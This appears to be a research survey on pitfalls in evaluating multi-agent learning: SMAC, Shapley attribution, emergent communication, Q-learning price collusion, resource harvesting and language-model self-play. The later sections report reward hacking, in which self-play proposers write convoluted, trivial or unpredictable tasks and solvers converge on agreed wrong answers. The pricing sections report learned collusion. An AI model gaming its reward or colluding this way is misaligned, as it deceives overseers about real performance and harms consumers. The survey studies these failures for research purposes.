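A team can also depend on the task always starting the same way. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy army. By 2022 the best algorithms won nearly every battle on most maps, and researchers often took this as evidence that agents had learned to coordinate with limited information.

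*SMACv2* (Ellis, Moalla and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training teams whose agents received only the time step and their own identity number. These blind agents could learn a fixed sequence of moves but couldn't adapt it to where the enemies were or how much health they had left. The study ran three seeds each of two standard algorithms, MAPPO (a version of PPO for teams) and QMIX (which learns to estimate the value of the team's joint actions). The published win rates are curves without exact percentages, so the table groups the maps by outcome.

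| Map | How the blind teams did |
|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | With MAPPO, won as often as teams with full observations |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | Won often, but clearly less than teams with full observations |
| 2c_vs_64zg | Learned nothing with MAPPO, did well with QMIX |
| MMM2 | Did well with QMIX |
| 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor | Learned no good policy with either algorithm |

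On 3s5z, three stalkers and five zealots fight an identical army. The units and starting positions are the same in every battle, and the enemy responds in nearly the same way each time, so a sequence of moves that wins once will usually win again. A game with no randomness always has an optimal policy that depends only on the time step.

A high win rate on the maps in the first row therefore doesn't show whether a team reacts to what it sees. A team with full observations may have learned to react even though it didn't need to. The blind teams provide evidence only about the maps, so to learn about a particular trained team, a researcher could move its starting positions slightly and see whether it still wins.

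The blind agents had one other source of information, SMAC's list of the actions available to each agent. Attacking an enemy appears on the list only when that enemy is in range, so an agent could assign a high probability to attacking and rely on the list to determine when it attacked. The results may therefore overstate how well a purely memorized sequence of actions would perform.

Ellis and colleagues then built SMACv2, which randomizes the units and starting positions. It keeps the list of available actions, but blind teams did not learn a good policy on any of its maps. Teams with full observations won roughly half their battles when the two armies were equal in size.

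The list of available actions caused more trouble in a harder version, in which only the first agent to see an enemy could go on seeing it. At first, this restriction made little difference, although it should have made the task much harder than when all agents could see every enemy in range. After the researchers removed the list and added a sixth agent to the team, the teams that could share sightings nearly solved some maps, while the others struggled to reach even modest win rates. Before concluding that hidden information is unimportant, researchers should check whether agents can recover it from another source.

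In another experiment, Ellis and colleagues trained a network to predict QMIX's value estimates, which are the future rewards it expected from each action. Even with all observations hidden, the error was only 5–10% of the average value for most of a battle. They take this as further evidence that SMAC is too predictable, but it is weaker evidence than the blind teams' wins. Values fall steadily as a battle nears its end, so a network can predict them well from the time step alone, but the choice between two actions may depend on a difference of 1%. The predictions were accurate even on maps where the blind teams failed completely.

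Researchers can withhold an agent's past observations instead of its current ones. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2026) used 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks to compare agents that had memory with agents that saw only their current observation. Memory gave a reliable advantage in only 43% of the scenarios (about 16), but all the trained policies used their history to some extent. A policy can therefore depend on information that doesn't improve its score. The test may miss small benefits, because it counts memory as useful only if the advantage is statistically significant.

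Hanabi may require less memory than its reputation suggests. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports that trained Hanabi agents use their observations, but that the game does not adequately test their ability to remember and reason about partners over time.

### Removing one agent

With a shared score, an agent that contributes nothing gets the same reward as its teammates. The direct way to find such an agent is to remove one agent, rerun the task and measure how much the score falls.

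Measuring an agent's contribution by how much the score drops without it works poorly when agents can stand in for each other. Suppose a team earns 10 points if at least one of two agents presses a button. Removing either agent leaves the score unchanged, so both seem to contribute nothing, yet removing both lowers the score to 0. If both agents must press the button, removing either one lowers the score by 10, so the two losses add up to twice what the team earned.

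The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over every order in which the team could assemble. In the first case, whichever agent arrives first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 5. In the second, the first to arrive adds nothing and the other adds 10, so each again averages 5. The contributions now add up to the team's 10 points, but the two cases look the same. Reporting the Shapley value together with the loss from removing each agent would show whether a team has a spare member or needs every member.

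Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a score for every possible group of agents, and a team of ten has 1,024 possible groups. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023) proposes a measure called Agent Importance that needs less computation. In a test with four agents, it correlated strongly with both the Shapley value and each agent's individual reward.

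The result also depends on how an agent is "removed". *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) compares having the agent do nothing, act at random or copy the action of a randomly chosen teammate. In one experiment, the average contribution differed by 73.1 reward units between doing nothing and copying, but by only 20.5 between acting at random and copying. Agents that acted at random or copied others ran into penalties unrelated to the missing agent's skill, so doing nothing seemed the most faithful option there. It might not be in StarCraft, where a unit that stands still can block a path or draw enemy fire away from its teammates.

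Removing an agent from a trained team shows how much that team relies on it. The remaining agents have never practised without it, so they may fail at a task they could have learned to do as a smaller team. Training the smaller team from scratch shows whether the task needs the removed agent.

### Messages that change nothing

Some environments let agents send each other messages that have no direct effect on the game. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reports a case where agents' messages matched what they did next even though the agents were not communicating.

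They trained pairs of agents on one-round games with new random payoffs each time. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted simultaneously. The researchers measured speaker consistency, which is how much information an agent's message gives about its own next action. It is zero if the message and the action are unrelated. They then repeated the training, replacing each message with a random one before it arrived.

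| Training | Reward, 2 actions | Consistency, 2 actions | Reward, 8 actions | Consistency, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.43 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Scrambled messages | 1.42 | 0.20 | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 1.41 | 0.03 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

Scrambling changed neither the reward nor the consistency by more than the margin of error. The agents had therefore learned to announce their actions even when nobody could receive the announcement. This happened because one network normally chose both the message and the action, so the computation behind the action also influenced the message. With separate networks, the relationship between message and action almost disappeared (third row).

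The listeners had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs. To test whether they did, Lowe and colleagues calculated the causal influence of communication by keeping the game fixed, substituting each possible message in turn and recording how the listener's action probabilities changed. Messages had almost no influence in 89.3% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight.

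Correlating messages with the listener's actions can miss real communication. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always chooses the best reply. Because the payoffs are random, the best reply to "I will choose A" is A in half the games and B in the other half. Over many games, messages and replies are uncorrelated, even though the listener uses every message.

Cutting off messages after training can lower a team's score even if the messages carried no information, because a network may react badly to an input it has never seen, such as a row of zeros. Lowe and colleagues recommend training one team with messages and another without, and comparing their rewards. If the first team earns more, the messages probably helped. If both earn the same, the first team may still use its messages, because the second may have found another way to coordinate, such as a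 fixed convention.

Causal influence, as Lowe and colleagues measured it, covers only the listener's next action, so it would miss a message that only matters ten steps later. It also counts any reaction, whether or not it helps the team. If an agent turned left whenever its partner sent a certain symbol, the measured influence would be high even if turning left never earned the team a point.

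## Pricing and harvesting: stable outcomes in mixed-motive games

In Hanabi and StarCraft, a higher score benefits every agent on the team. In a mixed-motive game, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so a stable outcome can reward some agents at the expense of others, or of people outside the game. Researchers have studied this with sellers that learn to set prices and with agents that harvest a shared resource.

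### The profit index

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) trains two sellers in a simulated market. In every period, each seller picks one of 15 prices without seeing the other's choice. Their products are similar but not identical, so the cheaper seller attracts some of its rival's customers. Each unit costs 1 to supply. If each seller maximized its profit for a single period, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, while a monopolist owning both would charge about 1.93.

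The sellers used Q-learning in its simplest form, with a table of estimates. Each entry, Q, estimates the total future profit from charging a given price after a given pair of previous prices. The seller updates only the entry for the price it has just charged:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how fast estimates change, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Both sellers start by choosing prices at random and gradually switch to the price with the highest estimate. Training ends when neither seller's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods.

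Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a profit index:

profit index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reports that each seller in this market earns 0.2229 per period at the competitive price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price. Sellers earning 0.32 each would have an index of (0.32 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229), or 85%. Trained pairs averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings. At one representative setting, the index was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

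An index of zero is a poor baseline for these figures. Most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive level, so two sellers choosing among them at random would earn 0.2799 each, an index of 50%. If the prices were spread evenly around the competitive level, random sellers would earn 0.1723 each, an index of −44%. The trained sellers had stopped exploring, so random exploration can't explain their index of 85%, but reporting the index for random pricing alongside it would make that figure easier to interpret.

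The index also covers only the period after training. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with δ = 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1% to its discounted total. At typical settings, the strategies took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about 19 months at one price a minute. A high index therefore doesn't show that a firm would gain by adopting the algorithm.

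### Forcing one seller to cut its price

High profits have at least two possible explanations, and the profit index can be the same under both. Each seller may have learned that its rival would answer a price cut with cuts of its own, or neither may have discovered that undercutting is profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call the first genuine collusion and the second spurious.

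To distinguish them, the researchers in the 2020 experiment forced one seller to deviate after training. It cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn it the most against the rival's current price, and then both sellers followed their learned strategies. The pattern looks like punishment followed by forgiveness if the rival cuts its price in response, prices later recover, and the first seller ends up with less discounted profit than if it had never deviated.

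After a forced price cut, the rival typically lowered its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable, costing the deviating seller an average of 3–4% of its discounted profit. Small cuts also provoked large responses. When one seller went from 1.85 to 1.82, the rival dropped to about 1.57. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system mechanically returning to its resting point would be unlikely to overshoot like this.

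They also trained sellers for which punishment could not work. Sellers without memory can't react to a past price cut, and sellers that ignore the future aren't deterred by punishment. Memoryless sellers had only slightly higher profits than the coarse price grid alone would produce. When δ fell to 0.35, the index dropped to 16%, and the grid could account for about 12 points of that.

### High prices from poor exploration

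Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had also trained memoryless, short-sighted sellers, but their prices settled well above cost. Calvano and colleagues (2023) attribute the difference in results to how the sellers explored.

The sellers in that study offered identical products that cost 1 to supply and that buyers would purchase for up to 2. One group explored prices at random. The other used optimistic initialization, which means starting with profit estimates that are far too high for every price. Trying a price lowers its estimate, so the seller keeps switching prices until the estimates match actual profits. Without memory, the random explorers almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while the optimistic sellers stopped at much higher prices. Optimistic sellers that had memory but hardly valued the future also kept prices high, and they did not punish forced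 price cuts.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that sellers can get stuck in this way without optimistic estimates. Every estimate starts at zero. If both sellers happen to charge the monopoly price every time while exploring, then with a learning rate of 0.15, the first update raises that price's estimate to 0.15 × 0.3375, or about 0.05, while every other estimate stays at zero. When exploration ends, both sellers keep the monopoly price because they have never tried undercutting. The same argument works for the competitive price, so the price they settle on depends on chance. The paper's lower bound on the probability of getting stuck comes from this single, unlikely sequence of choices, so it proves that the outcome is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

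*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) takes three conditions for spurious collusion from earlier work: little exploration, updates only to the estimates for chosen prices, and sellers that often choose the same price. A useful check is therefore to retrain the sellers with more exploration or with updates to every estimate at once. If prices fall to the competitive level, the original sellers had probably missed a profitable price cut.

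### Does the price war show a threat?

A market with only two prices shows how the forced-deviation test can mislead. In den Boer and colleagues' version, each seller earns 0.3375 if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low one. If only one seller charges the low price, it earns 0.3679 and its rival earns 0.1180.

Suppose seller 1 cuts its price, seller 2 responds with a cut in the next period while seller 1 stays low, and both then return to the high price. Over the two periods, seller 1 earns 0.3679 + 0.95 × 0.2229 = 0.580, compared with 0.658 if it had kept its price high. In den Boer and colleagues' example, this looks like successful punishment, but the strategies are not an equilibrium because seller 1 never reacts when seller 2 cuts first. Seller 2 could therefore undercut forever and earn 0.3679 every period. Forcing each seller to deviate in turn would have revealed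 this, and longer deviations would have shown how much seller 2 could gain.

When den Boer and colleagues trained pairs of sellers in this market, both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time by the end. Only about 43% of pairs had reached an equilibrium in which a threat supported that price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, froze every seller's strategy and then ran a wider set of tests on 1,024 trained pairs in the original 15-price market.

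| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| One seller cuts its price for one period | Rival's price falls in 1,013 pairs; the cut is unprofitable in 946 |
| One seller raises its price to the monopoly level | Rival's price falls in 960 pairs |
| Seller faces a scripted rival that punishes any undercut forever | 77% of sellers undercut it within four periods |
| Seller switches to an exact best response to its partner | Its discounted profit rises by 17.5% on average |
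| Sellers from different pairs play each other | Average price falls most of the way to the competitive level |

The second row weakens the case that the response is a threat against undercutting, since a seller protecting high prices would have little reason to punish an increase. Replying to an earlier finding of this kind, Calvano and colleagues considered it puzzling but still genuine collusion, because even textbook punishment strategies can respond to any departure from the agreed price. The response also isn't just noise, since the rival's price dropped to about 1.51 after a forced increase, well below the 1.70 it would average by choosing at random.

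The return to high prices is weaker evidence. In 914 of the pairs, every combination of previous prices eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so these pairs would have recovered from any disturbance. Pairs with random tables also returned to their starting prices 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained pairs, but took 14 periods instead of five.

The scripted rival is a less convincing test because it put the sellers in a situation they had rarely met in training. A seller that reliably punishes its usual partner could still play badly against the scripted rival.

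The best-response result is the strongest evidence against deterrence, because it means that a better-planned deviation would have been profitable. It also conflicts with the 2020 results of Calvano and colleagues. At their representative setting, both sellers played best responses in the situations they reached in about half of the sessions, and suboptimal play cost only 0.2% on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a pair of exact best responses only once in 1,024.

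Training may explain part of the difference, since it stopped after two million periods whether or not the strategies had settled. In five pairs trained with the original stopping rule, the average gain from a best response was still 10.4%. How the loss is measured may matter too. If 0.2% is the cost of one wrong price followed by the best possible play, making the same mistake in every period would cost 0.2% / (1 − 0.95), or 4%. Five pairs are too few to show how much of the gap remains.

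The two experiments produced more similar results when sellers faced new partners. When Calvano and colleagues rematched trained sellers, the profit index fell from 85% to about 20%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used an index of prices instead, which fell from 0.67 to 0.13. If both sellers charged the corresponding average prices, their profit indices would be about 87% and 22%. Like the Hanabi agents, the sellers had learned habits that worked only with a particular partner. However, the sellers in the 2020 experiment could keep learning after the switch, and they recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time.

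The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that competition authorities don't yet have reason to be especially suspicious of learning algorithms. Both sellers had to use the same algorithm with the same settings and price list, and start at the same moment, which would suggest an explicit agreement between the firms. This is a reasonable objection to treating the simulations as a forecast for real markets, but the simulated buyers still paid high prices.

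*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) contrasts the economist Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion, which requires reward and punishment, with the view that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy produces them. A regulator applying Harrington's definition would look for genuine collusion, which is successful learning from the sellers' point of view. Unlike spurious collusion, a working punishment strategy is therefore not a training failure, even though it may be the outcome that society most wants to detect.

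### Coordination that leaves prices looking normal

Regulators could also audit a seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) supports using calibrated regret, which checks, for each price the seller charged, whether another price would have earned more in the same periods. A simpler test compares the seller's total earnings with what the best single price would have earned, but some algorithms that keep prices high can pass it.

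*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes profitable coordination that passes both price and regret audits. Each seller's prices look competitive in isolation, but the sellers' prices move together. For example, suppose each seller in the two-price market charges the high price half the time. If they choose independently, all four price combinations are equally common and each seller averages 0.262. If their prices always match, each averages 0.280, or 7% more, although each still charges the high price half the time. Detecting this would require comparing the sellers' prices period by period.

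The paper reproduces this mechanism with language-model agents. It also points out that lawful shared infrastructure can produce the same evidence as a conspiracy, since two firms that rent the same model might set matching prices without any agreement. It therefore proposes asking how many independent decision-makers a market contains. Also using language models, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets where the models differ, and *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studies markets where buyers and sellers both submit offers.

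### A shared harvest that can run out

The sellers' rewards stayed high at their buyers' expense. Agents that share a resource can instead destroy the source of their own reward. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied this in a grid world where agents collect apples for one point each. The chance that an apple regrows in an empty spot depends on how many others remain within two cells:

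| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

An agent that takes the last apple in an area gains a point, but no more apples grow there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. If it leaves the apple, another agent may take it. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps, though firing it earns no direct reward. Each agent learned independently, using its own deep Q-network.

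Perolat and colleagues summarized each episode with four measures. Let N be the number of agents, T the number of steps, Rᵢ agent i's total reward and tᵢ the average step at which agent i collected its apples.

efficiency = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T

equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × (R₁ + … + R_N))

sustainability = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N

peace = N − (total steps that agents spent removed from the game) / T

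Efficiency is the group's reward per step. The fraction subtracted in the equality formula is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount. Peace is the average number of agents in play. If each of twelve agents were hit ten times in an episode and lost 25 steps per hit, they would lose 3,000 steps in total, and peace would fall from 12 to 9.

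Three runs with two agents show what a total can hide. In each, the agents collect 100 apples in 1,000 steps.

| Run | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | When they collect | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | Throughout | 0.1 | 1 | about 500 |
| B | 90 | 10 | Throughout | 0.1 | 0.6 | about 500 |
| C | 50 | 50 | First 200 steps | 0.1 | 1 | about 100 |

The equality formula counts run B's difference of 80 once in each direction, giving 1 − 160/400 = 0.6. Equality is the only metric that distinguishes run B from run A. In run C, the agents had nothing left to collect after step 200, which only sustainability shows.

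Equality and sustainability can both be misread. With N agents, equality is 1/N rather than zero when one agent takes everything, so its lowest value is 0.5 with two agents and 0.08 with twelve. Averaging equality over episodes can also hide who benefits. If the two agents in run B swapped places every episode, equality would be 0.6 each time, but their totals over many episodes would be equal. Sustainability can be high even when the agents collect very little. Two agents that collected only one apple each, at step 990, would score 990.

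### From plenty to collapse and conflict

During roughly the first 900 training episodes, the agents learned to move towards areas with many apples and stopped using the beam. Efficiency was near its peak, and peace rose. Sustainability, however, was already falling steadily because the agents were collecting their apples earlier and earlier. The problem was therefore visible in the sustainability metric while total reward was still high.

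The group's reward collapsed over the next 600 episodes. The agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they moved at random.

Efficiency and sustainability then recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels, while peace declined. The agents had learned to remove competitors with the beam, first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to regrow, so someone watching only total reward might have concluded that the agents had learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents' final behaviour was much less sustainable.

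Some agents also benefited from the beam more than others. In one experiment, only one of twelve agents could use it. That agent drove the others out of a small territory and harvested there sustainably, while the others generally depleted the rest of the map. When all twelve could use the beam, inequality was greatest on maps whose regions had a single entrance, which were easier to guard. The first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the reward for a long time. On a map where one region was also richer than the others, the other agents never caught up.

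Perolat and colleagues then estimated the rewards agents would get by choosing between a policy that used the beam and one that did not. Late in training, using the beam gave an agent more reward regardless of how many others used it, so the only equilibrium between the two policies was for every agent to use it. Average reward would have been highest if seven agents had not used it. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a test for gains from deviating would not have flagged the worse outcome.

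### Counting the buyers

All four measures cover only the agents, so in the pricing market they leave out the buyers unless someone adds them. Efficiency would be higher at the monopoly price, and equality would be perfect at either price. In this demand model, consumer surplus, the standard measure of what buyers gain beyond the price they pay, is 0.25 × ln(1 + 2e^(4(2 − p))) when both sellers charge p.

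| Per period | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' total profit | 0.446 | 0.675 |
| Equality between sellers | 1 | 1 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.715 | 0.327 |
| Profit and consumer surplus combined | 1.161 | 1.002 |

Moving to the monopoly price raises the sellers' profit by 51% and lowers consumer surplus by 54%. The total of the two falls by 14%.

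## Language models: self-play on games and invented problems

When a language model trains by self-play, its reward can be as uninformative as the pricing agents' profits, which could not show what their buyers had lost. This is because the model supplies its own opponents and sometimes its own problems and grades. In the simplest set-up, one model plays both sides of a text game. In another, the model acts as both a proposer, which invents problems, and a solver, which answers them.

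### Reasoning that disappeared

*SPIRAL* trained a model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a trading game, using one network for both players. An instruction specified which side the model was playing. On each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning and then its move. It received a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

The two sides of a game rarely have equal chances, so *SPIRAL* compares each result with what the same role usually earns in the same game. For every combination of game and role, it keeps a running average b of the reward R, known as a baseline:

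new b = 0.95 × old b + 0.05 × R

advantage = R − new b

The advantage then takes the place of the raw result in training.

Suppose the first player wins 80% of games and loses the rest. If a win earns 1 and a loss −1, the first player averages 0.6 and the second −0.6. Without baselines, a typical batch of games reinforces whatever the first player wrote and discourages whatever the second wrote. These effects would cancel over an unlimited number of games, but they add noise in a small batch. With the first player's baseline b at 0.6, its wins count as 0.4 and its losses as −1.6, so its average is zero. A single baseline shared by both roles would settle at zero and leave the rewards unchanged.

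Separate baselines help more when the game is more lopsided. They cut the average squared size of the training signal by 36% when one side wins 80% of games, and by 4% when it wins 60%.

Without separate baselines, the model's responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than a bare move such as "bet". *SPIRAL* reports this collapse within 100 training steps in one place and after 200 in another, and puts the steepest fall in maths scores at about step 150.

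| Measure | Without role baselines | With role baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | from about 2,000 characters to almost none | steady at 1,300–1,500 characters |
| General reasoning benchmarks | from 44% to 40% | from 40% to 47% |
| Size of training updates | erratic, then near zero after step 200 | steady |

Maths scores fell much further in the run without baselines, from 35% to 12%.

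As in the painting game, the players' results against each other could not show a decline that both shared. The win rate stayed flat even when self-play succeeded. Against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, the model won 52.3% of games at step 16 and 50.9% at step 384, although self-play on the three games raised a model's average over eight outside benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Response length and benchmark scores showed the decline because, like results against a held-out opponent, they don't depend on the training partner.

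Response length is easy to record but ambiguous, since a model may also write less because it has become more efficient. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) found that a model trained on invented coding problems gave shorter answers to easier questions. The shorter responses in *SPIRAL* can be identified as a failure only because maths scores also fell.

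Benchmark scores are also noisy. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, re-ran *SPIRAL*'s code, and the trained model scored 45% on 40 competition problems, compared with 50% for the untrained model. *SPIRAL* had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same problems. The five-point drop in *STRATAGEM* amounts to only two problems, and its scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests one attempt per problem. *SPIRAL* averaged its scores over 32 attempts per problem.

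### Inventing problems, with and without a filter

In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, a model writes small programming tasks and then solves them. Pu, Weng and colleagues used this design in *Survive or Collapse* (2026) to find out what keeps such training stable. The same model acts as proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, a computer runs the function to get the true output, and the solver makes 16 attempts to predict that output.

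They varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** An answer earns either 1 for matching the true output or the share of the 16 answers that agree with it. If 12 answers are the same, each of them earns 12/16 = 0.75, whether or not they are right.
- **The proposer's reward.** The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate on eight further attempts, so harder tasks pay more. Success means matching either the true output or the output that the proposer itself claimed.
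- **The filter.** With the filter on, a task enters the training pool only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. With it off, every readable task enters.

The researchers ran seven of the eight possible combinations, first in Python and then in a tiny language with 15 operators, where every valid expression produces exactly one whole number. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the tiny-language test.

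| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python accuracy | Tiny-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | true output | true output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | true output | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | own claim | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | true output | true output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | own claim | true output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | true output | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
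| Off | own claim | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the filter mattered far more than either reward. All three filtered runs learned, including one in which neither role's reward used the true output, while all four unfiltered runs ended below 0.01.

The tiny language helps separate two causes. Its expressions can't have ambiguous outputs, and there the unfiltered runs that rewarded correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy, while those that rewarded agreement fell well below it. Agreement is therefore a harmful reward in its own right when there is no filter. In Python, the correct-answer runs failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things such as random ordering or how the computer displays decimals, so the "true" output was something no solver could predict. (The tiny-language test had 150 expressions, which leaves a margin of error of about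 eight points. The gains in the filtered runs are therefore weak evidence of learning.)

### The gap between reward and truth

Pu and colleagues tracked the failure of the agreement reward with a simple difference:

gap = average agreement reward − true accuracy

If all 16 answers are the same and wrong, the reward is 1, the accuracy is 0 and the gap is 1. In both unfiltered Python runs with the agreement reward, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps. The solver's reward curve would have looked like complete success. The model also could not recover, because identical answers, like a batch of drawn games, give the training method nothing to learn from.

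A gap near zero doesn't prove that the model is doing well. If eight of 16 answers are right and the other eight all give the same wrong output, reward and accuracy are both 0.5. The gap can also be negative. If 12 answers are right and the other four are each wrong in a different way, accuracy is 0.75 but the average reward is 0.58. Researchers should therefore plot reward and accuracy as well as the difference between them.

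Two unfiltered runs used the agreement reward, and the one whose proposer used true outputs collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that cleaner tasks make it easier for the 16 answers to match. The evidence is weak, because both runs ended near zero in Python, and the run with true outputs finished higher in the tiny language, at 0.38 against 0.18.

### A leaking filter

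A real filter makes mistakes, so the researchers also let through a fixed share of the tasks it should have rejected. Both roles in this experiment were rewarded without reference to the true output. With a 5% leak, the gap in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the Python test fell only slightly, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was 0.651 with a 20% leak and 0.004 with a 40% leak.

This last failure did not show in an average over several kinds of test. At 40% leakage the average was 0.329, slightly above the 0.313 from before training, because it included easier tasks and tasks of other kinds. It fell below its starting value only at 70% leakage. The run with no leak reached 0.619, so comparing the 40% run with a clean one would have exposed the problem.

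The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on the proposer's output as well as the filter's leak rate. At a 5% leak rate, bad tasks make up about 5% of what enters the pool if half the proposer's tasks are bad, but 31% if 90% are bad. A researcher therefore needs to log the composition of the pool as well as the filter's error rate.

It is unclear how safe a small leak is. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but at step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 in the strict run. The run with a 5% leak from the beginning ended at 0.668. Either the timing of the leak matters or results vary a good deal between runs, and telling which would require repeating the experiment with more seeds.

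### Valid tasks that teach nothing

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability. That holds for the kind of collapse they studied, but a filter that checks only validity can't stop a proposer from writing valid but useless tasks.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One copy of the model, the solver, tried to prove the theorems. For each theorem it had not yet proved, a second copy, the proposer, wrote an easier, related one. The proposer got no reward if the solver never proved the new theorem or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise its reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate. A third copy, the guide, scored each new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward was multiplied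 by this score.

Without the guide, the proposer eventually learned to write long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. These statements earned the reward, which required only that they be provable but hard. The number of usable training problems rose sharply, so judging by that number, the proposer would have seemed to be improving.

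The number of original theorems proved was a better measure, and it was lower without the guide throughout training. Bailey and colleagues project that the share proved would level off at 65.5% without the guide and 67.1% with it. These projections are uncertain by about one percentage point, so the guide's long-run benefit may be small. A proposer that had no guide and did not see the unsolved theorems wrote many difficult problems, but training with it worked no better than training without a proposer.

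*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) reports an even clearer case in a task generator for code. After the generator learned to avoid one overused family of tasks, it switched to another, a very easy kind of text manipulation. Although 99.7% of its tasks were valid, only 1.8% were useful, meaning that the solver succeeded on one to three of eight attempts. A single topic accounted for 99.9% of the valid tasks. Measuring the share of tasks in the largest topic reveals this problem, while a validity filter would have passed almost all of these tasks.

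A proposer may also be able to earn its maximum reward whatever the solver does. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) calls this a dominant strategy. For example, if the proposer earns most when the solver succeeds half the time, it could write a program that prints the result of a coin toss, and the solver would predict the output correctly half the time however much it learned. Running each program twice, as Pu and colleagues' filter does, would catch a coin toss only half the time unless the system fixed the random numbers. Ten runs would miss it about one time in 500.

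Some proposers drift towards easy tasks because the reward favours them. *SPELL* (2025) trains models to answer questions about long documents. Its questioner tended to repeat trivial questions about the same document, which raised the answering role's success rate. Showing the questioner its recent questions and asking for harder ones helped prevent this. The proposer in *SCOPE* (2026) wrote generic tasks unrelated to the document unless a fixed judge screened them first.

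### Falling entropy

Entropy gives an earlier sign that a model is settling into a narrow set of responses. For a language model, researchers usually estimate it from the probability p that the model gave to each of the n tokens (words or parts of words) it wrote:

H = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

If the model gave every token a probability of 50%, H is 0.69. At 99%, it is 0.01.

Chae and colleagues measured this in Absolute Zero models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Entropy declined in both models, and the solver's entropy was consistently lower than the proposer's. Entropy stayed higher when they stopped training the proposer.

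Despite their lower entropy, the trained models did better than the originals when given a few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the originals did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training probably concentrated the models on solutions they could already find, which improves the first attempt but leaves less variety for later ones.

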